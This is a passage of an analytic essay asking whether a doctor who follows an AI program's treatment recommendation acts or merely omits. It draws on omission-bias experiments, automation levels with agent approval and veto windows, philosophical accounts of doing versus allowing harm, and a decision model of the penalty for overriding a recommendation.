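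McKenzie and colleagues found that people read defaults as recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess raise the converse idea, that a doctor may view a recommendation as a default action. The second may not follow from the first, since a recommended procedure doesn't happen by itself. The Dutch results suggest that preselecting an option has an effect beyond the advice it implies, so a recommendation that takes work to follow may well have less influence than a default.

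Some evidence suggests that recommendations can influence people without informing them. In two online experiments with 1,280 participants, *Beyond social influence* compared recommendations based on relevant social information with recommendations that were openly random. The two kinds had statistically indistinguishable effects on choices. Like the advice in the running example, a random recommendation gives no information about which option is better.

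A follow-up with 481 participants tested four possible explanations and found partial support for the idea that people follow recommendations to deflect responsibility. This motive could make a recommendation attractive in much the same way as a default, even if people don't feel that they did nothing.

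## Which features of an omission following a recommendation has

An omission usually has other features besides silence. When John lets Lendl order the peppery dressing, he doesn't move, Lendl's own order causes the illness, and Lendl would have fallen ill even if John had been at home. Any of these facts could explain why people judge John leniently. Spranca and colleagues tried to find out which ones matter, and their results help show how closely following a recommendation resembles an ordinary omission. The resemblance depends mainly on whether the program can carry out its own advice.

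### What makes an omission seem like one

In Spranca and colleagues' fifth experiment, 27 people read seven stories in which "you" do something wrong, such as cheating in an exam. Each story had two to four endings, and some pairs of endings differed in only one respect. Subjects rated how immoral each ending was and gave their reasons.

In one story, you are a soldier who wants to miss a radio message because it would send you on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna is pointing the wrong way and you leave it alone. In the other, you are standing next to the antenna and blocking it, and you stay there. You do nothing in either case, but if you had been elsewhere, the message would have arrived only in the second. Fourteen of the 27 people thought blocking the antenna was worse, and none thought the reverse. A second pair of endings made the same comparison between two actions,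 and again 14 people saw the expected difference.

The sixth experiment used the same stories with 32 people, who said which of two endings was worse and then marked each feature on a list as irrelevant or as making one ending worse. Spranca and colleagues excluded the 12 who saw no moral difference between any of the endings or gave extraneous reasons, so the counts cover only the other 20.

The table shows how many people saw the expected difference between two endings meant to differ in only one feature. Features tested with two pairs of endings have two numbers.

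| Feature | What differed between the endings | Experiment 5 (of 27) | Experiment 6 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | You pick up $100 that a cashier puts down by mistake, or say nothing about a mistaken $100 credit | 12 | 5 |
| **Another cause** | You push a neighbour's car downhill, or move a rock out of the path of a car with faulty brakes | 9 | 4 |
| **Absence** | The message would or wouldn't have arrived if you had been elsewhere | 14, 14 | 7, 7 |
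| **Detectability** | Other people could or couldn't see you take someone's change | 4 | 1 |
| **Number of ways** | You had nine ways to sabotage a prosecution, or only one | 5, 9 | 1, 0 |
| **Repeatability** | You could cheat the same way again, or never again | 9 | 2 |

Spranca and colleagues also asked about knowledge, meaning whether the harm would have happened if you hadn't known you could affect it. No pair of endings isolated this feature, but people often picked it from the list. Of the 20 people who compared letting the car roll with making it roll, 12 said it mattered that they would have behaved the same way if they hadn't known they could stop the car. Twelve also said it mattered that the car would have rolled in their absence, and 15 mentioned movement.

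The experiments identified movement, another cause, absence and knowledge as the important features, but the evidence for them is uneven. Absence has the best support because it was the only one that made a significant difference by itself in the sixth experiment. The test of movement did not isolate it, partly because some people thought the shop could more easily discover a mistaken credit. Another cause did no better than repeatability in the fifth experiment and only slightly better in the sixth. The evidence for it is mostly how often people cited it when an omission had several of these features. For example, 10 of the 20 people called it relevant in the story of a witness to a car accident.

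Spranca and colleagues suggest that three factors together lead people to think that omissions don't cause harm: another cause, absence and knowledge. Jamison and colleagues later confirmed the general pattern. People in their research saw a stronger link between a person and the outcome when the person acted than when the person refrained.

All of these stories are about people who do wrong for their own benefit or a friend's, while the doctor is trying to help her patient. The features are probably a better guide to what people count as doing nothing than to how much they would blame her. (Whether any of them should matter morally is a question for philosophers.)

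### Who carries out the advice

In the running example, the program can only give advice, but other systems can do more. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It is the source of a widely used ten-level scale of automation, which runs from full human control to a computer that ignores the human.

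*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto" before carrying it out.

Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, now use both of the higher arrangements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an approval gate, where the agent stops until the user responds, and a window of perhaps 30 seconds in which the user can cancel an action before it becomes final.

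To compare the three arrangements, suppose the infected patient's procedure is an infusion that a pump can deliver. The risks are the same as before, and the program recommends the infusion. The program might only display this advice and leave the doctor to set up the pump. It might prepare everything and start the pump once she approves. Or it might display a notice that the pump will start in ten minutes unless she cancels.

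The program contributes the same judgment each time, and the doctor can accept or refuse it each time. Only the way the judgment gets carried out is different. Here is how following the advice compares with an ordinary omission:

| Feature of an ordinary omission | Program only advises | Pump starts if she approves | Pump starts unless she vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't move** | No, she sets up the infusion | No, though a click is enough | Yes |
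| **There is another salient cause** | Partly: the program's advice | Yes: the program prepares and starts the infusion | Yes: the program starts the infusion by itself |
| **It would have happened in her absence** | No | No | Yes |
| **It would have happened if she hadn't known she could affect it** | No | No, unless she approves without reading | Yes |

The last two rows assume that nobody would take the doctor's place if she were away.

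### When the program only advises

Setting up the infusion on the program's advice has at most one of the four features of an omission, and that feature is one of the less well supported. The program is certainly a salient cause of what the doctor does. People tend to give a cause less weight when they can see another one (*causal discounting*), so she might feel that the program shares the responsibility.

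But the program differs from the faulty brakes in the story about the car. Faulty brakes can send a car downhill with nobody near it, whereas advice to give an infusion affects the patient only if somebody gives the infusion. Even though the brakes were faulty in both endings, 18 of the 27 subjects in the fifth experiment thought it worse to move the rock out of the car's path than to fail to put one there. If a cause that works by itself doesn't make moving the rock seem like an omission, it's hard to see why advice would make giving an infusion seem like one.

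It's also unclear how much responsibility people transfer from someone who takes advice to whoever gave it. In three experiments, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (*Responsibility for influencing others*, 2026) found that people hold those who can influence others more responsible, but don't consistently hold the people under their influence less responsible. Depending on the context, participants judged the people under influence more or less responsible than people who acted independently.

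In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people attributed more responsibility for a bad outcome to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. This suggests that following a program reduces a doctor's responsibility less than following a colleague would, at least in other people's eyes. It may still reduce it somewhat, since the study didn't include a comparison with people working alone.

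Only withholding the infusion has all four features. The doctor doesn't have to move, the infection is an obvious cause of any damage, and it would have run its course if she had been away or hadn't known about the treatment. By these criteria, she omits even though she overrides the program.

### When the program goes ahead unless she stops it

Under the veto arrangement, following the recommendation has all four features. The doctor sees the notice and lets the ten minutes pass, and the pump starts just as it would have if she had gone home. This is an omission in the ordinary sense. Frank is in the same position when he doesn't object to his manager's proposal, as is someone who lets a friend put down the injured deer.

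Cancelling the infusion is now the action, even though it leaves the patient untreated. Omission bias should therefore favour the infusion whether or not the doctor's view of the recommendation has changed. The change in default is enough to explain why letting the pump start feels like doing nothing, without any reclassification.

This doesn't apply if the doctor was with another patient and never saw the notice, since an omission has to be knowing. The automation scale doesn't capture this difference, because level 6 covers both a 30-second window and one that lasts all day. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* makes the related criticism that the scale puts automation and human control on a single dimension, when a system could be high in both.

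People can still assign a lot of blame for an omission of this kind. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars in which a human and a machine share control. In one story, the machine is driving towards a pedestrian and the human supervisor fails to swerve. In the second of three studies, participants gave the supervisor an average rating of about 70 for blame and causal responsibility, and gave the car and its maker about 60.

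When the machine was driving correctly and the supervisor took over and swerved into the pedestrian, the supervisor's blame rating was about 83. This looks like omission bias, since wrongly intervening drew more blame than wrongly failing to intervene. But in the story where the supervisor did nothing, the machine had also made a mistake, which may explain some or all of the difference. The supervisor who did nothing still got most of the blame that the one who swerved did.

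The doctor may also have done something earlier that made her later inaction possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that users could set which actions need approval, or that the system could learn this from their behaviour and stop asking about actions they always approve. If the system learned from a doctor's approvals, she might begin by actively approving infusions and end up silently allowing them, without ever deciding to change the arrangement. Allowing each later infusion would be an omission. If she had chosen the setting herself, though, she could hardly deny any involvement in those infusions.

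The guide recommends the cancellation window only for medium-risk actions, and explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. An infusion with a 15% chance of causing permanent brain damage would clearly need explicit approval. So if designers take this advice, doctors will rarely be able to follow a recommendation by omission when the risk is this serious.

### A single click

Approval is harder to classify. Suppose the program has done nearly all the work by filling in the drug, the dose and the rate, and the doctor only has to click "approve", which takes a second.

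Effort isn't a good test, however. Spranca and colleagues chose stories in which acting took barely more effort than refraining, and many people still thought acting was worse. Sam only has to work a switch to send the train down the other track. Doctors also order drugs through a computer when no program has advised them, and a pharmacist and a nurse do the rest. If a click were too slight to be an action, much ordinary prescribing would be an omission.

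What the click controls matters more. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person, and argues that the commander can still be blamed because "without the pressing of the start button, nothing would have happened". The doctor's approval is similar. If she doesn't click, the pump stays off and the infection continues untreated, so her click clearly counts as an action under the absence test.

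Under the veto arrangement, the same movement of her finger could be part of an omission. If she clicks "OK" to clear the notice from her screen, and the pump would have started anyway, her click has no effect on the patient.

She has left a record, though, which may affect how others judge her. In *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011), some wrongdoers pressed a button to decline to rescue a victim. The button clearly had no effect on the victim, but people judged these wrongdoers as harshly as those who had directly caused a death. According to the paper, people condemn omissions less because omissions usually leave little evidence that anyone made a choice.

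This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of detectability in Spranca and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that versions of the story about the change differed in whether anyone could see a theft, while pressing the button proved that the person had chosen not to help. A doctor who clicks "reject" on a recommended infusion leaves the same kind of proof. She has omitted to treat, but if these results carry over to medicine, people may not judge her as leniently as they usually judge omissions.

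*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a category for users who mainly approve an agent's actions, and one of its open questions is how to prevent "meaningless approvals". A doctor who approves every pump order out of habit, without reading it, would click whether or not she knew the order could harm the patient. Her approval has something in common with an omission, because her knowledge makes no difference to what she does. But the pump wouldn't start without her approval, so it seems better to call this a careless action than an omission.

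People who click to accept a recommendation may feel that the click is a formality. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people who could only accept or reject a single action saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than people with more options did. They rejected the action in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it couldn't save the drone. A doctor can change what happens to her patient by rejecting an infusion, so she has less reason to feel that her click is a formality.

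### A doctor whose replacement would have done the same

Suppose the program only advises, but every doctor in the hospital follows its advice. If this doctor had been at home, a colleague would have seen the same advice and given the same infusion. That the outcome would have happened in her absence is the best supported of the four features of an omission, which raises the question of whether she only let it happen.

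Nobody would have stood near the antenna if the soldier had been absent, whereas someone else would replace an absent doctor. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied this kind of replacement. Participants saw villages where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together, and judged how responsible each was for the success. They held workers less responsible when the village could have replaced them more easily, either because it had more people in the same trade or because those people were more likely to be available.

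Wu and Gerstenberg explain this with a model in which a person's responsibility depends on how likely it is that the outcome would have been different if someone else had taken their place. They tested the model only on good outcomes but expect it to apply to bad ones too.

The doctor's share is much smaller under the model than under the usual test of what would have happened if she had acted differently. Suppose the infusion causes brain damage, and would have done so whoever gave it. If she had withheld it, the patient would have had an 80% chance of escaping damage, since the infection carries an independent 20% risk. The model instead replaces her with a colleague who has a 90% chance of following the program. The patient then escapes damage only if the colleague withholds the infusion and the infection does no harm, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%.

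A program could therefore make a doctor seem less responsible just by making her colleagues more likely to agree with her. The effect could be small. If the recommendation raised the colleague's chance of giving the infusion from 33% to 42%, the size of the shift in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the chance of a different outcome would fall from about 54% to 46%.

There is some evidence that people excuse themselves this way. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Falk and Szech (2013) in which people could earn money by letting a mouse be killed. Participants felt less responsible when more people could have taken their place. But people seem less willing to accept this excuse when they judge the morality of a choice. In some versions of the car accident story from Spranca and colleagues' experiments, another witness saw the accident and behaved the same way. Only 4 of 27 subjects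 thought this made a difference when the witness lied, and 3 when the witness kept quiet. In the sixth experiment, only one of the 20 subjects saw the expected difference in each comparison, and two saw the opposite.

Being replaceable doesn't turn the doctor's treatment into an omission, though it may well make her feel less responsible. Her colleague could have produced the same result only by giving the infusion, so the patient gets it only if some doctor acts, whereas the infection can progress without anyone acting. A doctor who gives a standard treatment without any program is also often just as replaceable, and nobody thinks she is doing nothing.

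## Philosophical tests for doing and allowing harm

A doctor who performs a recommended procedure has little in common with the people in Spranca and colleagues' stories who did nothing. But those stories only show which features people respond to, and people could be wrong about what makes something an omission. Someone who thinks that following advice really is an omission could argue for it like this:

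1. To omit is not to depart from the default course.
2. A recommendation sets the default course.
3. Someone who follows a recommendation does not depart from the course it sets.

So following a recommendation is an omission.

The argument needs "default course" to mean the same thing throughout. If it means what will happen if the doctor does nothing, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false for any program that only gives advice, because without treatment the infection will progress whatever the screen displays. If it means the course people expect her to take, a recommendation might set it, but then keeping to the default course is not always an omission. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on orders does what everyone expects of him, and nobody would call the shooting an omission, although an order creates a much stronger expectation than advice does.

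This is a strong reason to reject the argument. But philosophers have struggled to say what separates actions from omissions, and some of them give expectations a role, so a version of the argument might still succeed on one of their accounts.

Most philosophers who write about this subject distinguish doing harm from merely allowing it, which is slightly different from distinguishing actions from omissions. The two distinctions usually coincide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives cases where they may not. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by inaction. A donor who phones to cancel a payment may only allow a starving child to die, even though phoning is an action. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, concludes that the two distinctions are separate and that both matter morally. A doctor who plainly acted could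 therefore still claim that she merely allowed any brain damage the procedure causes.

### Counting the ways she could have moved

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a test that counts the ways a person could have moved at the time. The person does harm if most of those movements would not have led to the harm, and allows it if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because the slug would have survived nearly anything else he might have done. If he fails to move the slug out of the path of a car, he allows its death, because nearly anything else he might have done would also have left it there.

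By Bennett's test, a doctor who performs a procedure recommended by an algorithm does any harm it causes, because most of the other things she could have done, such as writing up her notes or going for lunch, would not have led to that harm. The recommendation doesn't change what those other actions would have led to. If a pump will start unless she cancels it, then by the same test she allows any harm it causes, because most of the things she could do would let it start.

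Critics have challenged Bennett's test with cases in which someone keeps still. If Henry stays motionless, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, but any movement by Henry will prevent this. By the test, Henry kills Bill by staying still, though most people think he only lets Bill die. Bennett replied that staying still can sometimes be doing harm, as when someone suffocates a person by continuing to sit on her chest. The objection does not help the doctor's case, because the doctor has to move in a specific way.

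Frances Howard-Snyder's objection to Bennett's test uses a case closer to her situation. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin waits nearby, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan might have done would have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's test absurdly implies that Sassan merely allowed it.

The doctor whose colleagues would all have followed the same advice is in a similar position, since most of the things she could have done would end with the patient having the procedure. Bennett's test would imply that she merely allowed any harm. Woollard thinks such tests go wrong because they rely on the assumption that people who do harm must make the difference to whether it happens. She suggests applying the tests to the person's behaviour instead of to the harm. Very few of the ways this doctor could have moved would have amounted to performing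 the procedure, so performing it was an action, whatever her colleagues would have done.

### Starting a sequence or letting it run

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's part in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. In her account, people do harm by *initiating* a sequence or by *sustaining* one that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm by *forbearing to prevent* a sequence already under way, or by *enabling* it, that is, removing an obstacle that would have held it back.

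A doctor who withholds the procedure chooses not to prevent the infection from damaging the brain. If she performs it, she initiates a new sequence that runs from the procedure to any damage it causes. Foot would count this as doing harm even if, as the doctor might object, the program initiated the sequence by displaying its advice and she only let it continue. The advice has no effect unless someone acts on it, so by following it she sustains a sequence that would otherwise have ended, and someone who sustains a sequence "initiates a new stage" of it.

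The pump that waits for the doctor's approval is a harder case, because only the lack of her approval prevents the infusion. She removes that obstacle when she clicks to approve, which seems like enabling harm and therefore like allowing it.

This reasoning would excuse too much, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Schaffer's observation that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier. An executioner who opens a trap door also removes what was holding the victim up. Samuel Rickless thinks removing a barrier normally counts as allowing harm, but he makes an exception for the executioner because nothing threatened the victim until the trap door opened. The infusion doesn't threaten the patient until the doctor clicks, so she initiates the sequence too.

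If the pump will start unless she cancels it, and she doesn't, she forbears to prevent the infusion, and on Foot's account she merely allows any harm it does. Warren Quinn's account can give a different answer. He thought people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action and allow it when that contribution is an inaction, but he made an exception for objects that act on a person's behalf. Suppose you are on a train to rescue people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train but don't, because you want it to take you to the people drowning. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, since the train is acting as your agent. If you had left it running for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

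A doctor who lets the pump start because she wants the patient to have the infusion resembles the passenger who wants the train to keep going. On Quinn's view, she does any harm the infusion causes, even though not cancelling it is an omission in the ordinary sense. She would merely allow the harm if she didn't cancel the infusion because another patient needed her, and she wouldn't have minded a colleague cancelling it. Doctors who accept a recommendation usually want the treatment to go ahead, so Quinn's exception could cover many cases of silent following.

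### When an absence counts as part of the cause

Woollard considers Foot's account the most promising but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how independent of a person's behaviour a sequence must be for that person to count as merely letting it run. Her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) tries to fill this gap. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains Woollard's answer using cases about a car with someone inside it on a slope above a cliff.

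If X pushes the car, a chain of positive facts connects X to the death: X pushed, the car rolled, and it went over the edge. Woollard calls facts like these *substantial*, and a person does harm when an unbroken chain of them leads from her behaviour to the harm. If the car is already rolling and X doesn't put a rock in its way, only the absence of a rock connects X to the death. An absence is usually a condition for the sequence rather than part of it, so X allows the death. Woollard says X also allows the death by removing a rock that was already there, unless the rock belongs to the victim or the victim has some other special claim to it.

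But an absence can be substantial if it goes against what everyone takes for granted, which Woollard calls our *normal presuppositions*. On her account, the absence of the actor who stays at home is part of the sequence that disappoints the audience, because people presuppose that actors turn up.

Unlike in the earlier tests, expectations matter in this one, and a recommendation might affect them. Suppose the doctors in a hospital have performed the procedure on the program's advice for so long that everyone expects it. A doctor who withholds the procedure might then be like the absent actor, and do the harm that the infection causes instead of allowing it.

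Expectations don't have the reverse effect on a doctor who treats. The fact that she performed the procedure is positive, and on Woollard's account positive facts are substantial whether or not anyone expected them. So a recommendation could at most turn overriding it into doing harm. It couldn't turn following it into allowing harm, and reclassification would need both changes.

A possible exception is that the procedure might damage the brain by interrupting its blood supply, which would put an absence in the middle of the causal chain. Blair points out that a stabbing also kills through an absence of blood flow, and doubts that Woollard's account can explain why stabbing would still count as doing harm in a place where it was common. Surely nobody would conclude that the attackers there merely allow their victims to die. It would be just as strange to say that doctors no longer do harm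 because everyone has got used to a procedure's side effects.

### What is usual, required or merely advised

Evidence that norms affect causal judgments gives more support to the premise that a recommendation sets the default course. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8).

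In their medical example, a hospital intern wants to give a patient a drug and needs two signatures. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The attending doctor also signs, despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery (3.9) than the pharmacist's (2.5). Blame for the outcome can't explain this difference, because the outcome was good.

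A doctor who follows a recommendation is in some ways like the pharmacist. The patient wouldn't have received the drug without the pharmacist's signature, but people were reluctant to call the signature a cause because it was routine. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people looking for a cause imagine something normal in place of something abnormal, and rarely the reverse. If advice makes treatment the normal choice, people may be slow to see treatment as the cause of a patient's brain damage.

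That doesn't make the treatment an omission, just as it doesn't make the pharmacist's signature one. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that both signatures have the same place in the causal structure, and that norms affect only which one people single out. Their example also included a rule-breaker to single out. When a doctor follows good advice and the patient is unlucky, there may be nobody else to single out. Philosophers also disagree about what such judgments show. *Norms in Actual Causation* argues that the judgments better support an analysis of causation that leaves norms out.

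McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, includes norms in her analysis, but only for omissions. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, doesn't water it either. The plant would have lived if either man had watered it, yet only Barry's omission seems to have caused its death. McGrath explains this by arguing that it would have been normal for Barry to prevent the death, where "normal" means what is supposed to happen by some standard. This needn't be what usually happens, since even an unreliable alarm clock is supposed to ring on time.

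A standard in this sense can come from what is usual. McGrath imagines Alan, who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. One week he forgets and the plant dies, and his omission is a cause of its death because he had watered it regularly. Doctors who nearly always follow a program's recommendations could create a standard in the same way, but it would come from their habit, so a new program's first recommendation wouldn't create one.

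What is *required* depends on things like promises, rules and professional duties. If a hospital ordered its doctors to follow the program, they would be required to perform whatever procedure it recommended. The hospital's rule would create this requirement, and the program would only determine which procedure was required.

Advice has less force than a promise or a rule, because a person who turns it down hasn't broken either. The FDA's guidance treats software recommendations as advice. In the running example, even before any advice appeared, the doctor was arguably supposed to perform the procedure because it carries the lower risk, so the recommendation agrees with a standard that already applied to her.

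A new standard also doesn't cancel old ones. McGrath describes Larry, an inveterate liar who promises to water a plant and lets it die. This is normal for Larry, but it isn't normal by the standard of promising, and that is enough to make his omission a cause of the plant's death. Likewise, a recommendation could make treating normal by one standard, but the doctor would still be subject to the standard that doctors shouldn't injure their patients.

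Frances Kamm argues that the right baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene, except in cases where more than one cause would have been enough. She rejects the idea that expectations could set the baseline. She was answering a worry raised by an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people chose between two plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first plan would "save 200", 72% chose it. When the same plan meant that "400 will die", only 22% did. If a change of wording can shift the baseline this much, intuitions about doing and allowing might be equally unreliable. On Kamm's view, the doctor's baseline is what would happen to the patient without treatment, whatever the program recommends.

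According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm's reply already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. Colombo still thinks intuitions about the distinction are reliable in standard cases, though less so in unusual ones. A doctor performing a procedure with her own hands seems fairly standard. Cases where a machine does more of the work may be less settled. Woollard argued in 2023 that whether people who design and use machines do or allow harm depends partly on norms and conventions that have yet to be established.

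### Whose course of events it is

A doctor who follows a recommendation by definition doesn't depart from it. But the argument also assumes that if she is continuing a course of events, it doesn't matter whose course it is. Work on withdrawing aid suggests that it does.

*Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan, 1993) discusses a person who jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has put there. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off a patient's respirator kills him, but a doctor who does so with official sanction lets him die. As Woollard explains McMahan's rule, removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided the barrier and it either needs more from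 the provider or isn't yet working.

Critics suspect that the enemy's malice distorts these judgments. Woollard therefore compares two people who each move a net to save their own wife. The first uses his own net, and the second takes the jumper's. She still thinks only the second does harm.

McMahan also allows that one person can act on another's behalf. A doctor who disconnects a patient at the request of the person providing the aid may therefore merely let the patient die, because she is withdrawing that person's aid for him. Even if a doctor who follows a program's advice is similarly acting for the program, she has no better excuse than the program would have had if it had acted itself. A program that performed the procedure with a robotic arm would be injuring the patient, not withdrawing aid, and so would a doctor who performed it on the program's behalf.

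The rule gives the same result when a program recommends turning off a respirator. A doctor on the team providing the respirator lets the patient die if she follows the recommendation, but an enemy who reads it over her shoulder and turns off the respirator before she can kills the patient. They differ in their relation to the aid, which the recommendation doesn't change.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, think this rule confuses what people do with what they are entitled to do. On their view, turning off a working respirator causes the patient's death whoever does it, though it may well be permissible. A person lets something happen only if it would have happened had she made no decision. Turning off the respirator clearly fails this test, since it wouldn't have happened if the doctor had been unconscious.

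They also find it odd that on McMahan's view a provider who removes aid lets the patient die, while one who leaves it in place lets him live. They argue that if one option is letting something happen, the alternative should be causing something. This objection applies even more clearly to reclassification. If performing the procedure is letting the advice take its course, and withholding the procedure is letting the infection take its course, the doctor does nothing whichever she chooses.

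Sometimes the doctor began the course of events herself. Suppose she set the pump to start automatically on the program's advice, and today she doesn't cancel an infusion. Jason Hanna gives a more sinister example, in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and in the afternoon can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. She ought to warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence seems worse than an ordinary failure to help, though it isn't a second killing. If this is right, the doctor has a stronger duty to check the infusion than a colleague who happens to find the pump counting down.

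### Whether the distinction matters morally

Even if following advice were an omission, that would help justify what the doctor did only if omissions are easier to justify than actions. Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, deny that they are. Bennett thought the number of other movements that would have led to the same harm was morally insignificant. He thought people commonly see killing as worse than letting someone die because it's usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone. When the two are equally easy and nothing else differs, he saw no moral difference between killing and letting die.

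Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues for the same conclusion by asking which rules people have reason to want others to follow. If a vaccine is half as likely to kill a girl as the disease it prevents, she should want others to vaccinate her, because a rule against causing harm would put her in more danger. The same reasoning applies to the infected patient, who faces a 15% risk or a 20% one. Baron allows that some people may care for its own sake about how a harm comes about, but doubts that many do. He also cites Peter Singer, who in 1979 used similar reasoning to argue that the duty to help the global poor is as strong as the duty not to hurt them.

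Even McMahan, when comparing killing one person to save two with letting the two die, finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost.

Critics of the distinction often rely on two cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Quinn answered that the distinction is about how much it takes to justify a harm, and that an unjustified omission can be as wicked as an unjustified killing. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's house without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's.

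Quinn thought that doing harm needs more justification than allowing it because people's bodies belong to them. If others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, he would have no real say over his own body. Woollard adds that a person's body wouldn't really belong to him if he had to put it at the service of anyone in greater need, so morality also leaves people some freedom to allow harm.

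Kamm defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by comparing what the victims lose. Someone whom another person lets die loses only life he would have had through that person's help, whereas the victim of a killing normally loses life he would have had anyway. Likewise, in the running example, most of the patients whom the procedure injures would have come through the infection unharmed, so they lose something they didn't owe to the doctor. Those whom the infection injures lose only what her treatment would have given them. A recommendation doesn't change which group any patient is in.

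For defenders of the distinction, a doctor who follows advice to treat needs a stronger justification than one who leaves the patient alone. This doctor has one, because the right Quinn describes protects a person's say over what happens to his body, and the patient used his say by leaving the decision to her. She also chose the option with the lower risk for him. If the program had recommended a procedure that she knew carried a 25% risk, she would not have this justification, and calling the treatment an omission wouldn't provide one.

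## Recommendations as reference points: a model and three hypotheses

On nearly all of these philosophical accounts, a doctor who performs a recommended procedure has acted. The advice may still change what she does, because going against it can leave her worse off even if she learns nothing new about the patient from it. McLaughlin and Spiess turned this idea into a mathematical model.

### Two kinds of error

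In the model, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The main example is a judge who can jail a defendant before trial (the safe option) or release him (the risky one). If he would have returned to court without committing a crime, jailing him is an error with a loss of c_I. If he would have failed to return or committed a crime, releasing him is an error with a loss of c_II. Correct decisions carry no loss.

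Let p be the probability that the defendant would abscond or offend. The expected cost of releasing him is p × c_II, and the expected cost of jailing him is (1 − p) × c_I. The judge does best to release him if the first figure is no larger than the second, which means

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

Suppose a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful jailing, so that c_I = 1 and c_II = 3. The threshold is then 1/4, and she releases anyone whose risk is 25% or lower.

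Now a program recommends one of the options. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that an error causes a larger loss if the judge made it against the recommendation. If she releases someone the program recommended jailing and he commits a crime, the loss is c_II + Δ_II. If she jails someone the program recommended releasing and he would have behaved, the loss is c_I + Δ_I. The loss from errors she makes by following the recommendation is the same as before.

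When the program recommends jail, the expected cost of release therefore rises to p × (c_II + Δ_II), while the cost of jailing stays the same. When it recommends release, the cost of jailing rises to (1 − p) × (c_I + Δ_I). Comparing the two options again gives a new threshold in each case:

| Program's recommendation | The judge releases if p is at most | With c_I = 1, c_II = 3, Δ_I = 2, Δ_II = 4 |
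|---|---|---|
| **None** | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 0.25 |
| **Jail (safe)** | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 0.125 |
| **Release (risky)** | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the judge would release a defendant with a 20% risk and jail one with a 40% risk if she had no advice. She would do the opposite in each case if the program recommended it, even though the advice doesn't change her estimate of the risk.

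Real recommendations often change the judge's estimate, because the program may have information that she lacks. For this reason, p in the model is her estimate after she has seen the recommendation. If advice to jail someone raised her estimate from 20% to 30%, she would jail him even without a penalty, and this would be a sensible use of the advice. The penalty instead changes how much risk she will accept. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a pattern in bail decisions that fits this second kind of influence.

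### More following, and sometimes worse decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the penalty for overriding a recommendation never makes people less likely to follow it (Proposition 1). As the penalty grows without limit, the chance that someone wrongly overrides the recommendation falls to zero, because people override only when they are sure.

Under their Proposition 2, larger penalties never improve decisions and can make them worse, where decision quality is measured by the ordinary losses from error, without the penalties. For example, a penalty can lead a judge to disregard something she noticed in court that the program has no record of. In some settings, people would decide better without recommendations than with any system of recommendations.

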